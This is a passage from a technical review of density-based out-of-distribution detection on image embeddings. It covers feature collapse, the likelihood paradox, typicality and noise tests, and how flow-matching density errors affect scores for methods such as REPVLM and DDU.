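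Järve and colleagues compared the base term with the full density for the same diffusion models. On the ImageNet classes, using the base term alone raised the AUROC from 0.52 to 0.59 for similar collections and from 0.64 to 0.71 for more distant ones. The base term was also slightly better on CIFAR-10 but slightly worse on CIFAR-100. In one training run, the base term separated familiar from unfamiliar images after 59 of the 2,000 passes through the data, while the full density did not at that point. Järve and colleagues attribute this to diffusion models learning the noisiest stages first.

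## What if the encoder places unfamiliar inputs among familiar ones?

A density model receives only an input's embedding, so the NLL score can't reflect anything that the encoder leaves out. If the encoder places an unfamiliar input among familiar ones, the input's score is low, and a better density estimate won't raise it. Researchers call this problem feature collapse ("features" are the numbers in an embedding).

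### An encoder that discards one number

Suppose each input consists of two numbers, a and b. In the familiar data, the two are independent and both follow a standard normal distribution. The encoder's training task depends only on a, so the encoder returns z = a and discards b. Now compare an ordinary input with one whose b is ten standard deviations from the average:

| | Ordinary input (1, 1) | Unfamiliar input (0, 10) |
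|---|---|---|
| NLL of the input itself | 2.84 | 51.84 |
| Embedding z | 1 | 0 |
| NLL of the embedding | 1.42 | 0.92 |

The unfamiliar input is extremely improbable, but its embedding is the most probable one, so it scores lower than the ordinary input. It also has the same embedding as (0, 0), the most typical input, so no method that uses only embeddings can tell these two inputs apart, whether it is a flow trained on unlimited data or a nearest-neighbour search. An attacker can create such an overlap by altering an input until its embedding looks ordinary.

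An encoder can cause nearly the same problem without discarding b entirely. Suppose it returns (a, b/100). Familiar embeddings now have a standard deviation of 0.01 in the second number, and the unfamiliar input has the value 0.1 there. That is still ten standard deviations from the average, so an exact density would add 50 nats to its score. But a learned density usually blurs fine detail. If it spreads the second number by an extra 0.1, the unfamiliar input is only about one standard deviation from the average, and its score rises by 0.5 nats.

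### Making the encoder preserve distances

Classifiers are especially prone to feature collapse because their training only rewards telling the listed classes apart. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) demonstrates this on two crescent-shaped classes of points by placing a Gaussian process, a model that normally becomes less certain away from its training examples, on top of a network's features. The combined model remained certain far from the training data when it used an ordinary network, but became uncertain there and in the gap between the crescents when it used a network designed to preserve distances.

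Preserving distances means limiting how much the encoder can shrink or stretch them:

K_L · d(x₁, x₂) ≤ d(f(x₁), f(x₂)) ≤ K_U · d(x₁, x₂)

Here f is the encoder, d is a distance, and K_L and K_U are positive constants. The lower limit rules out collapse. The encoder z = a violates it for any K_L, because (0, 0) and (0, 10) are 10 apart but have the same embedding. The upper limit prevents small changes to the input from causing large changes in the embedding.

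*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) uses two standard components to encourage both limits. A residual connection adds a layer's input x to its output g(x), giving x + g(x). Spectral normalisation caps how much g can stretch distances. If the cap is 0.5, two inputs 10 apart get values of g at most 5 apart, so the results are between 5 and 15 apart. The guarantee weakens with depth. After ten such layers, the results could be only about 0.01 apart.

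Their method, DDU, then fits a normal distribution to the features of each class and adds these into one density. It treats a low density as a sign of ignorance. DDU measures ambiguity separately, by the entropy of the class probabilities, which is high when the network divides its probability among several classes. Nautiyal and colleagues cite DDU as a precedent for using density as a sign of ignorance and describe REPVLM as applying the same reasoning to frozen vision-language models.

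In one test, the familiar inputs were handwritten digits, some of them ambiguous, and the unfamiliar ones were pictures of clothing. The densities of the two groups did not overlap with a residual network and spectral normalisation, but they overlapped with two older architectures that had neither residual connections nor spectral normalisation. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of spectral normalisation, and Mukhoti and colleagues note that residual connections alone may already help.

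They also compared DDU with the entropy of a single network and with the disagreement among several separately trained networks. The table gives the AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images:

| Familiar and unfamiliar images | Entropy | DDU density | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and house numbers | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| ImageNet and ImageNet-O | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.55 |

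On the small CIFAR images, DDU does as well as five networks while using only one. On ImageNet-O, a difficult set of images from outside ImageNet's classes, DDU is the best of the three methods but not far above guessing. Using a wider residual network raised its AUROC only to 0.63.

Preserving distances between images may not be enough to prevent this. Two photographs of the same dog can differ in almost every pixel, while a dog and a cat in the same pose can look alike. An encoder could therefore preserve pixel distances quite well and still place a new kind of animal among the familiar ones.

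DDU is still used, and the uncertainty library *probly* (2026) describes DDU's distance preservation as approximate. The constraint must be applied while the encoder is trained, so users of a frozen model such as CLIP can't add it later. Mukhoti and colleagues suggest that contrastive training on very large datasets might also produce suitable features, but they didn't test this.

### Errors that a better density can't remove

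Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the problem is more fundamental than the choice of score or network. Feature-based methods measure whether an input's features are unusual, but users of OOD detection want to know whether the input comes from a different source, and the two answers can differ. Where the features of familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap, no score based on those features can separate the inputs.

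The clearest example is a small classifier trained only on airplanes, cats and trucks, which it tells apart with 95% accuracy. It was then tested on dogs. The features that separate cats from airplanes and trucks do not separate cats from dogs, so the features of cats and dogs overlapped almost completely. Distance from the nearest class average, adjusted for the spread of the features, barely distinguished the dogs from the familiar images, with an AUROC of 0.537 (0.5 is chance).

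To find out how common such overlap is in larger networks, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate ImageNet features from those of an unfamiliar collection. Unlike a real detector, the classifier had examples of both, but it still made errors on the harder collections. They call these errors irreducible, and the errors decreased only slowly as models got larger. Even with the largest version of DINOv2, the AUROC was below 0.95, where 1 is perfect, on ImageNet-OOD, a collection of objects from outside ImageNet's classes.

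A linear classifier gives only an estimate of whether familiar and unfamiliar features are impossible to separate, because it needs a flat boundary between them. If familiar features form a tight cluster with unfamiliar features all around it, a linear classifier can do no better than chance, while a density separates the groups perfectly. A weak density score also doesn't prove that the encoder has lost the information needed to tell them apart. In Bhuyan's tests on corrupted images, density scores from DINOv2 embeddings performed close to chance, while nearest neighbours did well with the same embeddings.

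Variation in irrelevant features can also hide the difference that makes an input unfamiliar. Suppose an embedding has 512 independent numbers, each with a standard normal distribution for familiar inputs, and an unfamiliar input is shifted by 5 in just one of them. The shift adds an average of 12.5 nats to the NLL score, but the score varies between familiar inputs with a standard deviation of 16 nats, so the shift is easy to miss. If the density used only 32 of the numbers, including the shifted one, the standard deviation would be 4 nats and the shift would stand out.

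Li and colleagues found a similar effect in real networks. Keeping only the directions in feature space that worked best for a given unfamiliar collection raised the AUROC of the distance score by more than 10 points on average, but the best directions differed between collections. For one network, the directions chosen to detect ImageNet-OOD made it harder to detect textures and wildlife photographs. A user who doesn't know what kind of unfamiliar input to expect can't choose the best directions in advance.

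A better density estimate can even make detection worse. Li and colleagues fitted a normal distribution to each ImageNet class, then gradually replaced the measured spread of the features with an equal spread in every direction. As the density's fit to familiar images worsened, its detection of ImageNet-OOD steadily improved.

### Is the source of an input the right question?

One could reply that the NLL score is meant to detect ignorance, not a change of source. If the encoder handles a photograph from a new collection well, a low score is correct. Li and colleagues argue that in many applications a model should handle mild changes, such as scans from a different hospital, rather than flag them. In those cases, unusual features may be a better reason for a warning than an unfamiliar source.

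They also distinguish a model's ignorance from an input's source when they discuss epistemic uncertainty. A model with unlimited training data becomes certain of its parameters, but inputs from other sources still exist. In an experiment with airplanes, dogs and trucks, they estimated the uncertainty in a classifier's last layer. As the training data grew, this uncertainty became less useful for detecting unfamiliar inputs. This is a failure at OOD detection, but epistemic uncertainty should behave this way by definition.

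DDU provides some evidence that feature density can measure ignorance, because the images with low density were ones a classifier could learn from. Mukhoti and colleagues started with 20 labelled digits and repeatedly labelled the five images with the lowest density, retraining the classifier each time. It reached 90% accuracy with 160 labels, compared with 245 when they chose images by entropy. The advantage grew when the pool had 60 ambiguous digits for every clear one. DDU then reached 70% accuracy with 240 labels, while choosing by entropy never got above about 50%.

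But this reply doesn't help with the dogs. A classifier never trained on dogs is ignorant of them, and they fall outside its training data. A useful score should therefore be high on either view, but the features make the dogs look like familiar cats. Comparing several such classifiers might not help either, because they could all make the same mistake.

CLIP is less likely to confuse cats with dogs, because its training captions mention both. Embeddings are more likely to overlap when images differ only in a detail that captions rarely describe, such as a hairline crack in a machine part. Training does little to make CLIP represent such a crack, so a photograph of a cracked part could have almost the same embedding as one of an intact part.

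### Why does REPVLM fail with SigLIP?

REPVLM's score correlates with CLIP's errors on ordinary ImageNet photographs, but not with SigLIP's. Ju and colleagues repeated their selective-classification tests with a SigLIP encoder, using densities fitted to three proxy datasets of captioned web images: Conceptual Captions, DataComp and LAION. The table gives the Spearman correlations. The last column is for embedding norm, which needs no proxy dataset.

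| Test images | REPVLM, Conceptual Captions | REPVLM, DataComp | REPVLM, LAION | Embedding norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | −0.693 | 0.573 | −0.290 | 1.000 |
| Food101 | 0.940 | 0.988 | 0.939 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.920 | 0.863 | 0.790 | −0.588 |
| ObjectNet | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.988 |

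A negative value means that accuracy tended to fall as more high-scoring images were rejected. On ImageNet, the sign depends on the proxy dataset, but accuracy after 90% rejection was similar for all three proxies (78.9%, 77.9% and 78.3%). This suggests that REPVLM's score was nearly uninformative on ImageNet, rather than strongly reversed. The score still worked well on the three collections with unusual poses, artworks and sketches.

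Ju and colleagues attribute the difference to texture. They tested a SigLIP 2 model and explain that later versions of SigLIP add training objectives that bring local detail into the embedding. The embedding's density would then depend partly on surface patterns as well as on what the image shows. Sketches and artworks are unusual in both texture and content, so the score still works for them. Errors on ordinary photographs mostly come from confusing similar classes, and variation in texture could hide the weak link between density and error. The embedding would then contain too much irrelevant information, which is the opposite of feature collapse, where it contains too little relevant information.

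The explanation is plausible, but Ju and colleagues did not measure how much texture affects the density. Nautiyal and colleagues again found a negative correlation for REPVLM on ImageNet when they used an original SigLIP model, trained with the sigmoid loss and without the later objectives. The added objectives therefore can't be the whole explanation. This model's density also didn't seem especially sensitive to texture, since the blurry CIFAR-100 images stood out much less than they did with CLIP.

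The replication is only partial. It used a larger encoder and one proxy dataset, and ProbVLM behaved differently. In the earlier test, ProbVLM's correlation on ImageNet was −1.000 with two of the three proxy datasets. Here it worked well, reaching 83.5% accuracy after 90% rejection, compared with 79.7% for REPVLM. GeoFlowVLM, which also measures how well the image matches the predicted label, reached 81.0% with a correlation of 0.675. Nautiyal and colleagues suspect that the problem is the image density, which REPVLM and GeoFlowVLM both use.

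Other density scores also did badly in Ju and colleagues' test. On ImageNet, the Gaussian mixture had a correlation of −1.000 with all three proxy datasets, and whitened CLIP had a negative correlation with all three. So poor training of REPVLM's flow is probably not the only cause.

The length of SigLIP's embeddings was a useful signal on ImageNet. Rejecting the 90% of photographs with the shortest embeddings raised accuracy to 86.3%, more than seven points above REPVLM with any proxy dataset. REPVLM can't use this signal because scaling the embeddings removes differences in length. But length isn't a reliable replacement for REPVLM. On CIFAR-100, the correlation for length was negative, and accuracy after 90% rejection was 72.5%, compared with 78.7% for REPVLM fitted to Conceptual Captions.

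## Can an exact density rate unfamiliar inputs as probable?

Density is probability per unit of volume, so an input can have a very high density even though the data source almost never produces anything like it. Such an input gets a low NLL score and counts as familiar. A better density model can't fix this, because the true density has the same property. Researchers first found the problem, which they call the likelihood paradox, in models of images. There is less evidence on embeddings, and it is harder to interpret.

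### High density, almost no probability

Suppose familiar embeddings are vectors of 1,024 independent numbers, each from a standard normal distribution. Unfamiliar embeddings have the same centre but half the spread, so each number has a standard deviation of 0.5. The exact density of the familiar data gives a vector x the score

NLL(x) = 512 ln 2π + ½‖x‖²

The score depends only on length, and shorter vectors get lower scores.

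| | Familiar | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| Typical length | 32 | 16 |
| Average squared length | 1,024 | 256 |
| Average NLL score | 1,453 | 1,069 |
| Standard deviation of the score | 22.6 | 5.7 |

The unfamiliar vectors score 384 nats lower on average than the familiar ones, so their density is about 10¹⁶⁷ times as high. Almost every unfamiliar vector scores lower than every familiar one, so the AUROC is 0. Yet the chance that the familiar source produces a vector of length 16 or less is below 10⁻¹⁴¹.

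The difference in volume explains how both can be true. Compare two thin shells of equal thickness around the centre, one at distance 16 and one at distance 32. The outer shell has 2¹⁰²³, or about 10³⁰⁸, times the volume of the inner one, while the inner shell's density is only 10¹⁶⁷ times as high. The outer shell therefore holds about 10¹⁴¹ times as much probability. Nearly all samples have a length close to 32, even though the density is highest at the centre. *Towards Out-of-Distribution Detection with Divergence Guarantee in Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes this region, called the typical set, as a ring whose radius is the square root of the number of dimensions.

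Distance to the nearest neighbours, which often outperformed density in earlier tests, also fails here, because an unfamiliar vector is only about 36 from a familiar one, while two familiar vectors are usually about 45 apart.

### House numbers that outrank photographs

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained Glow, a normalizing flow, on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. Contrary to their expectation, the model gave pictures of house numbers a higher density than held-out CIFAR-10 photographs. The average NLL was 2.39 bits per dimension for house numbers and 3.46 for CIFAR-10. Each image has 3,072 dimensions, so the difference is about 2,300 nats per image. Similarly, a model trained on pictures of clothing gave handwritten digits a higher density than clothing.

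Two other kinds of image model behaved the same way, and stopping Glow's training early did not help. However, a model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 photographs a higher density than house numbers.

Nalisnick and colleagues also examined the two terms of the change-of-variables formula separately. The base term was slightly lower for house numbers, as it should be, but the volume term was much higher and outweighed this difference. The volume term is the counterpart of the divergence integral, which alone determines REPVLM's ranking. However, the volume term can't be the only cause, because house numbers still received higher densities in a version of Glow whose volume term was the same for every image.

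*Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) traces the problem to what such flows learn. Each layer uses some pixels to predict the others, and the density is high when the predictions are accurate. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours in any kind of picture, especially on a plain background, so a flow trained only on clothing could predict the missing pixels of handwritten digits very well.

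The flows had enough capacity to separate two collections of images, giving one a high density and the other a low one, and did so when Kirichenko and colleagues explicitly trained them to. Ordinary training doesn't encourage this. Restricting the part of each layer that makes the predictions improved detection, and so did fitting the flow to high-level features of the images instead of their pixels. The second improvement is a good sign for REPVLM, which also fits its flow to the output of another network.

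### A preference for simple images

The house numbers may be one case of a wider pattern. Lu, Hao and Chen (2026), in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, ranked the CIFAR-10 test images by density under several models. Smooth, plain images ranked highest and busy, textured ones lowest, and models with very different designs often produced similar rankings. The rankings from a diffusion model and from PixelCNN++, which predicts an image pixel by pixel, had a Spearman correlation of 0.89. The PixelCNN++ ranking also had a correlation of 0.90 with a ranking by JPEG file size, smallest first.

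In two of three models, the density ranking of test images hardly depended on the training data. Lu and colleagues retrained the models on only the training image with the lowest density, which was the same image for all three. Glow's new ranking correlated with its old one at 0.84 to 0.89, depending on how long it had trained. The correlations were 0.94 and 0.96 for iGPT, a pixel-by-pixel model, but 0.13 for PixelCNN++. An exact density for a training set of one busy image would not be higher for plain images, so part of the paradox must come from the networks rather than from density itself.

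For two encoders, I-JEPA and DINOv2, the study estimated image density from how much the encoder stretches the space around each image, which is the idea behind JEPA-SCORE. On ImageNet photographs, the rankings from both encoders and the diffusion model correlated with JPEG simplicity at about 0.51 to 0.66. A high JEPA-SCORE may therefore partly reflect how simple an image is rather than how common it is. DINOv2 did not show this pattern on CIFAR-10, which Lu and colleagues attribute to enlarging such small images. These results concern the density of images, whereas REPVLM measures the density of embeddings.

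### How entropy can outweigh a difference

The paradox has a simple expression in terms of averages. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, split the average log-density into two parts. For any distribution Q and model density p_θ,

E_Q ln p_θ = −KL(Q‖p_θ) − H(Q)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the model matches Q, and H(Q) is the entropy of Q, which measures how spread out it is. Writing the same equation for the familiar distribution P and subtracting gives

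E_P ln p_θ − E_Q ln p_θ = KL(Q‖p_θ) − KL(P‖p_θ) + H(Q) − H(P)

The left side is positive if familiar inputs have the higher average log-density, as a detector needs. In the example with 1,024 numbers, the model is exact, so KL(P‖p_θ) is zero. The other terms are

KL(Q‖p_θ) = 512 × (0.25 − 1 − ln 0.25) = 325.8

H(Q) − H(P) = 512 × ln 0.25 = −709.8

and their sum is −384.0, the gap found above. The unfamiliar data differ from the model by a huge 326 nats, but their lower entropy more than cancels this.

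If the unfamiliar numbers had a standard deviation of 2 instead of 0.5, the two terms would be 826.2 and 709.8. Both would favor the familiar data, for a total lead of 1,536 nats. This fits the one-way effect in the image experiments, where models rated unfamiliar images as more probable when those images were more uniform than the familiar ones.

### Needles and discs

In *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) explain why simple data can have a high density under a model that never generates them. Their example is a mixture of two normal distributions in three dimensions. In a version with illustrative numbers, 99.9% of the probability lies in a flat disc, with a standard deviation of 1 in two directions and 0.0001 in the third. The other 0.1% lies far away in a thin needle, with a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and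 0.0001 in the other two.

The needle has 1/1,000 of the disc's probability but only 1/10,000 of its volume, so the density at its centre is about ten times as high as at the centre of the disc. Still, on average, only one in 1,000 samples would come from the needle. If the real data all came from the disc and the needle were a mistake in the model, it would lower the average log-density of the data by just 0.001 nats, so training would barely penalise it.

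The local intrinsic dimension at a point is the number of directions in which the data extend around it, which is two in the disc and one in the needle. If the unfamiliar data extended in more directions than the familiar data, a high density there would cover a lot of volume and so hold a lot of probability, and the model would generate such inputs. Models don't do this in practice, so Kamkari and colleagues expect the paradox only when the unfamiliar data are simpler.

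A little noise would push points off the needle without changing their overall spread much, and house numbers behave similarly. Lu and colleagues added noise that raised the pixel variance of the house-number images from 0.05023 to 0.05027, compared with 0.06262 for the CIFAR-10 photographs. Glow then gave the noisy house numbers a lower density than the photographs. (The paper gives the noise variance as 0.0064, but the small rise in pixel variance matches a standard deviation of 0.0064, less than two of the 255 brightness steps.) The ranking reversed while the variance hardly changed, so the house numbers' lower pixel variance, which Nalisnick and colleagues had given as a partial explanation of the paradox, can't fully explain it.

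### A change of coordinates can reverse the ranking

Density also depends on the units or coordinates that describe an input. Suppose a measurement x lies between 0 and 1 and has density 2x, so high values are the common ones. Someone else records x² or x³ instead. Neither change loses any information, because x can be recovered exactly, but the densities change:

| | At x = 0.3 | At x = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
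| Density of x | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Density of x² | 1 | 1 |
| Density of x³ | 2.22 | 0.74 |

Squaring makes all values equally dense, and cubing reverses the original density ranking. Both effects come from the stretching described by the change-of-variables formula. Cubing squeezes low values together and spreads high values apart.

In *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, Le Lan and Dinh (2020) use changes of coordinates to show that densities carry less information than people had assumed, even when the density is exact and the data has few dimensions. They conclude that detecting anomalies by density depends on strong assumptions, which researchers should state.

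The encoder sets the coordinates in which the NLL score measures density. Whitening, which Betser and colleagues applied to CLIP embeddings, multiplies every density by the same factor, so the ranking of inputs stays the same. But a second encoder could keep all the information in CLIP's embeddings, stretch some regions more than others, and produce a completely different ranking. Anyone using the score therefore needs a reason to think that the encoder's distances are the right ones. CLIP's training gives a partial reason, since it arranges embeddings by how well images and captions match, but it doesn't aim to make density a measure of familiarity.

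### What the remedies fix and what they cost

A typicality test measures how far an input's NLL is from the average NLL of familiar data, so it flags unusually low scores as well as unusually high ones. In the example with 1,024 numbers, it separates unfamiliar vectors from familiar ones perfectly, because the unfamiliar vectors are 384 nats from the average and the familiar ones are rarely more than 70 nats from it.

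The test fails if unfamiliar inputs have ordinary scores. The vector (32, 0, 0, …) has exactly the average score, although the familiar source would never produce a number 32 standard deviations from its mean. Zhang and colleagues created a similar case with images by doubling the contrast of the house numbers, which made their densities under Glow coincide with those of CIFAR-10 photographs.

In *The Signal in the Noise*, Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) instead run a flow-matching model backwards from an image and test whether the resulting noise values look like independent draws from a standard normal distribution. One statistic tests the shape of their distribution, and another tests for patterns between positions. The vector (32, 0, 0, …) would clearly fail. The table gives AUROCs for models trained on the familiar images. The faces come from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs.

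| Familiar and unfamiliar images | Plain density | Typicality test | Noise test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and house numbers | 0.105 | 0.790 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 and faces | 0.496 | 0.421 | 0.671 |
| House numbers and CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.986 |
| Faces and house numbers | 0.179 | 0.656 | 0.986 |
| Faces and CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.688 | 0.910 |

The first row shows that flow matching does not avoid the paradox. The typicality test helps most where plain density fails badly, and makes the other three results slightly worse. It also flags familiar images that are simple. In the first comparison, it ranked CIFAR-10 photographs with plain backgrounds as the most suspicious. If used with REPVLM, a typicality test would reject the images with the lowest scores, which are usually the ones CLIP classifies most accurately.

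The noise test did better in all five comparisons, but it does not use the divergence. Like logpZO, it could therefore miss an input in an empty gap between two groups of data. The second statistic also depends on the order of the pixels, but the numbers in an embedding have no natural order.

Kamkari and colleagues measure the local intrinsic dimension as well as the density and accept an input as familiar only if both are high, which would exclude the needle. For a flow, estimating the dimension requires the full table of how every output changes with every input. Bomatter and colleagues consider this too much computation for flow-matching models of images. Embeddings should require less, since REPVLM's network is small, but still far more than the few random probes REPVLM now uses.

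Another option is to score inputs by the ratio of the density to that of a second, background model. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem point out that the entropy then cancels on average. A change of coordinates cancels as well, because it multiplies both densities by the same factor. If the background model in the example were the exact density of the unfamiliar vectors, the log-ratio of the familiar vectors would be 1,152 nats higher than that of the unfamiliar ones, whereas their log-density is 384 nats lower. But users rarely know what the unfamiliar inputs will look like, and a poor background model can make detection worse. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) reports tests in which a ratio raised the AUROC for CIFAR-10 and house numbers from 0.03 to 0.85, but lowered it from 0.98 to 0.09 with handwritten digits as the familiar images and clothing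 as the unfamiliar ones.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Resultant*, found that most remedies for the hard cases do not consistently perform as well as plain likelihood on the easy ones.

#### Adding noise to unfamiliar inputs

Kim and Yoon's remedy is to add noise to unfamiliar inputs, which raises their entropy. In the example, noise with variance 1 would raise the variance of the unfamiliar numbers from 0.25 to 1.25. The average NLL of the unfamiliar vectors would then move from 384 nats below that of the familiar vectors to 128 nats above it. Adding the same noise to the familiar vectors would cancel the benefit, so the method has to add more noise to unfamiliar inputs before identifying them.

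It does this by comparing embeddings. A pretrained ResNet-152 image classifier embeds the test image, and λ is its highest cosine similarity to any stored embedding of a familiar image. The method adds noise with standard deviation 0.4 × (1 − λ) to the pixels, then computes the density of the noisy image with an ordinary flow. These are the AUROCs for some of the ten pairs of collections:

| Familiar and unfamiliar images | Plain density | With added noise | Noise alone | Similarity alone |
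|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and house numbers | 0.026 | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-100 and house numbers | 0.028 | 0.936 | 0.946 | 0.953 |
| CIFAR-10 and faces | 0.635 | 0.983 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Faces and CIFAR-10 | 0.582 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

For the "noise alone" column, Kim and Yoon replaced the flow's image input with noise scaled by the image's similarity. Detection was as good or slightly better, so the flow did not need the image. The similarity alone worked at least as well, and Kim and Yoon do not claim to beat it. Most of the information evidently came from the ResNet embeddings.

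The flow can still help when the similarity is poor. With artificial similarities that alone reached an AUROC of only 0.76, the full method reached 0.78 to 0.82. But the familiar images in that test were house numbers, a case where plain density already works almost perfectly.

### Do embeddings have the same problem?

An exact density on the sphere can behave like the one in the first example. Suppose an embedding's density is proportional to e^(683c), where c is its cosine similarity to some average direction. In 1,024 coordinates, typical embeddings then have a similarity of about 0.5. An embedding that pointed exactly in the average direction would score about 341 nats lower than typical ones, although the source would never produce it.

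The whitened CLIP embeddings that Betser and colleagues measured varied in length more than five times as much as normally distributed vectors would. A length of 20 would be about 11 standard deviations below the average for normal vectors, but only about two below it for the CLIP embeddings. Some images unusually close to the centre are therefore familiar, and their low scores can be correct.

Embeddings also leave out much of the pixel detail that caused problems in the image models. This may be an advantage of A3 being false. If embedding density were exactly proportional to the density of images in pixel space, smooth, simple images would tend to get low NLL scores whatever they showed.

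In the OOD tests on REPVLM, the unfamiliar collections scored higher overall than web images, so no case was as extreme as the house numbers. But Nautiyal and colleagues report a milder case in their check of how well the densities fit. They compared held-out images from the web collection used for training with four other collections. The figures are average NLLs in nats per dimension, so a more negative value means a higher density.

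| Images | GeoFlowVLM, CLIP | REPVLM, CLIP | GeoFlowVLM, SigLIP | REPVLM, SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out web images | −4.01 | −3.49 | −3.83 | −3.59 |
| Flowers | −4.04 | −3.51 | −3.79 | −3.52 |
| Birds | −4.02 | −3.46 | −3.78 | −3.50 |
| Everyday scenes (Flickr30k) | −3.90 | −3.35 | −3.82 | −3.57 |
| Everyday scenes (MS-COCO) | −3.91 | −3.38 | −3.80 | −3.55 |

With CLIP, both methods give flower photographs a slightly higher average density than the web images. The difference is about 31 nats per image for GeoFlowVLM and 20 for REPVLM. The REPVLM figure is less certain because its averages vary by about 0.01 per dimension between training runs.

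This could be an instance of the likelihood paradox. The flower collection covers only 20 kinds of flower, so its embeddings should have much lower entropy than those of a million assorted web images. By the decomposition above, lower entropy alone can reduce the average NLL. With CLIP, the everyday scenes have the lowest densities. They usually contain several objects, so this is what we would expect if simpler images get higher densities.

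The flowers could also be familiar, since the web has many flower photographs and CLIP has probably seen plenty of them. Suppose flowers make up 1% of the web images and the test photographs are just like them. The divergence KL(Q‖P) is then ln 100, or only 4.6 nats, compared with 326 in the first example. A low score would be right, because the source would produce such an image once in a hundred draws and only the collection's name would be new.

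Both explanations predict a low NLL, so the averages can't show which one is correct. Counting the flower photographs among the training pairs would help, because the explanations differ in how much probability the flowers have.

The SigLIP results suggest that the encoder matters too. With SigLIP, the flowers and birds have a lower density than both the web images and the everyday scenes. The photographs and the web collection are the same for both encoders, so neither the number of flower pictures in the training data nor a general preference for simple pictures can explain the change. The two encoders arrange the same images differently, which is enough to change which images have a high density.

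## What goes wrong when the density is poorly estimated, and how can one tell?

Errors in the learned density can spoil the NLL score even when the encoder separates unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones and the true density would rank them correctly. Some errors arise in training, because the network learns velocities rather than densities and sees a limited sample of embeddings. Others arise in scoring, which follows the flow in a few large steps and estimates the divergence with random probes.

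### Small velocity errors, large density errors

Flow matching penalises errors in the velocity, but the density depends on the velocity's divergence, which is a sum of slopes. The learned velocity can be very close to the true one and still have very different slopes, so the density estimate can be poor even when the velocity error is small.

Suppose the true distribution is uniform on a circle. The noise then already matches the data, and the correct velocity is zero everywhere. The network instead learns

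v(x) = 0.01 sin(100x)

where x is the angle in radians. The average squared error is only 0.00005, and no particle moves more than 0.01 radians. But the slope of v is cos(100x), which ranges from −1 to 1. At points where the velocity is zero and the slope is −1, particles gather for the whole unit of time, and the density ends up 2.72 times too high. About 0.03 radians away, where the slope is +1, the density ends up 2.72 times too low. The NLL scores of these two points differ by 2 nats when they should be equal.

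Errors in the score can grow with the number of dimensions. For 1,024-dimensional embeddings on a sphere, the divergence is the sum of 1,023 slopes. If each slope is off by 0.1 in the same direction along the whole path, the score is off by about 102 nats.

Huang, Transue and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Flow Matching by Aligning Flow Divergence*, work out how such errors build up along the flow. They prove that

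TV ≤ ½ E |div(u − v) + (u − v) · ∇ln p_t|

Here u is the correct velocity field and v the learned one. TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the true and learned distributions give to any region. E averages over time and the correct positions of the particles, and ∇ln p_t points in the direction where the true log-density rises fastest. The bound depends on the divergence error as well as the velocity error.

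In the circle example, the true density is flat, so the second term is zero. The average absolute value of cos(100x) is 0.64, so the total variation distance is at most 0.32. The actual distance is 0.31.

Huang and colleagues use the bound to design a better loss. The divergence of the correct field is unknown, but each training path has a known velocity and divergence. Comparing the network with these gives a loss that is at least as large as the expectation in the formula. Minimising this loss alone worked poorly, because the divergence and velocity terms can cancel, so they minimise a weighted sum of it and the ordinary loss. The combined loss gave better densities on synthetic data and better generated videos and DNA sequences. REPVLM and GeoFlowVLM both use the ordinary loss. Switching to the combined loss would require computing the divergence during training, which flow matching avoids.

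A learned density can be close to the true one in total variation distance and still give rare inputs inaccurate scores. If a region has a true probability of one in a million and the learned density gives it one in a thousand, the distance can be as small as 0.001, but scores in that region are about 6.9 nats too low.

Han, Liao and colleagues (2026) show in *FlowCPO*, a method for adapting image generators to human preferences, that under certain regularity conditions the average NLL is at most the ordinary flow-matching loss plus a constant. These conditions must exclude ever finer ripples like those on the circle, since such ripples can raise the average NLL without limit while the velocity error stays tiny. The bound also applies only to the average over the data, not to any single input.

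### The density between training points

Ng and colleagues proved that the correct velocity field minimizes the loss on the sphere. With a finite proxy dataset, however, the correct field is useless for measuring familiarity, because the score would only distinguish images in the dataset from all others. Ju and colleagues write the target distribution as a sum of point masses, one on each proxy embedding. A flow that matched this distribution exactly would carry every particle to one of these points, so proxy embeddings would have an NLL of minus infinity and all others would have an NLL of plus infinity.

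For a useful score, the network has to spread some probability around each proxy embedding, and the amount of spreading can change the ranking. Suppose the training data consist of nine points at 0 and one at 3, and the model replaces each point with a normal distribution. These are the NLL scores of two new inputs:

| Standard deviation of each normal distribution | Input at 0.5 | Input at 3.1 |
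|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11.2 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 1.1 | 3.2 |

With narrow distributions, the input at 3.1 is more familiar because it has a very close neighbour. With wide ones, the input at 0.5 is more familiar because it is near nine points instead of one. Both widths are reasonable ways to fill the gaps, and the ten points alone do not determine which is right.

In this simple model a person chooses the width, but in flow matching the amount of spreading depends on the network's design, size and training time, and can vary between regions.

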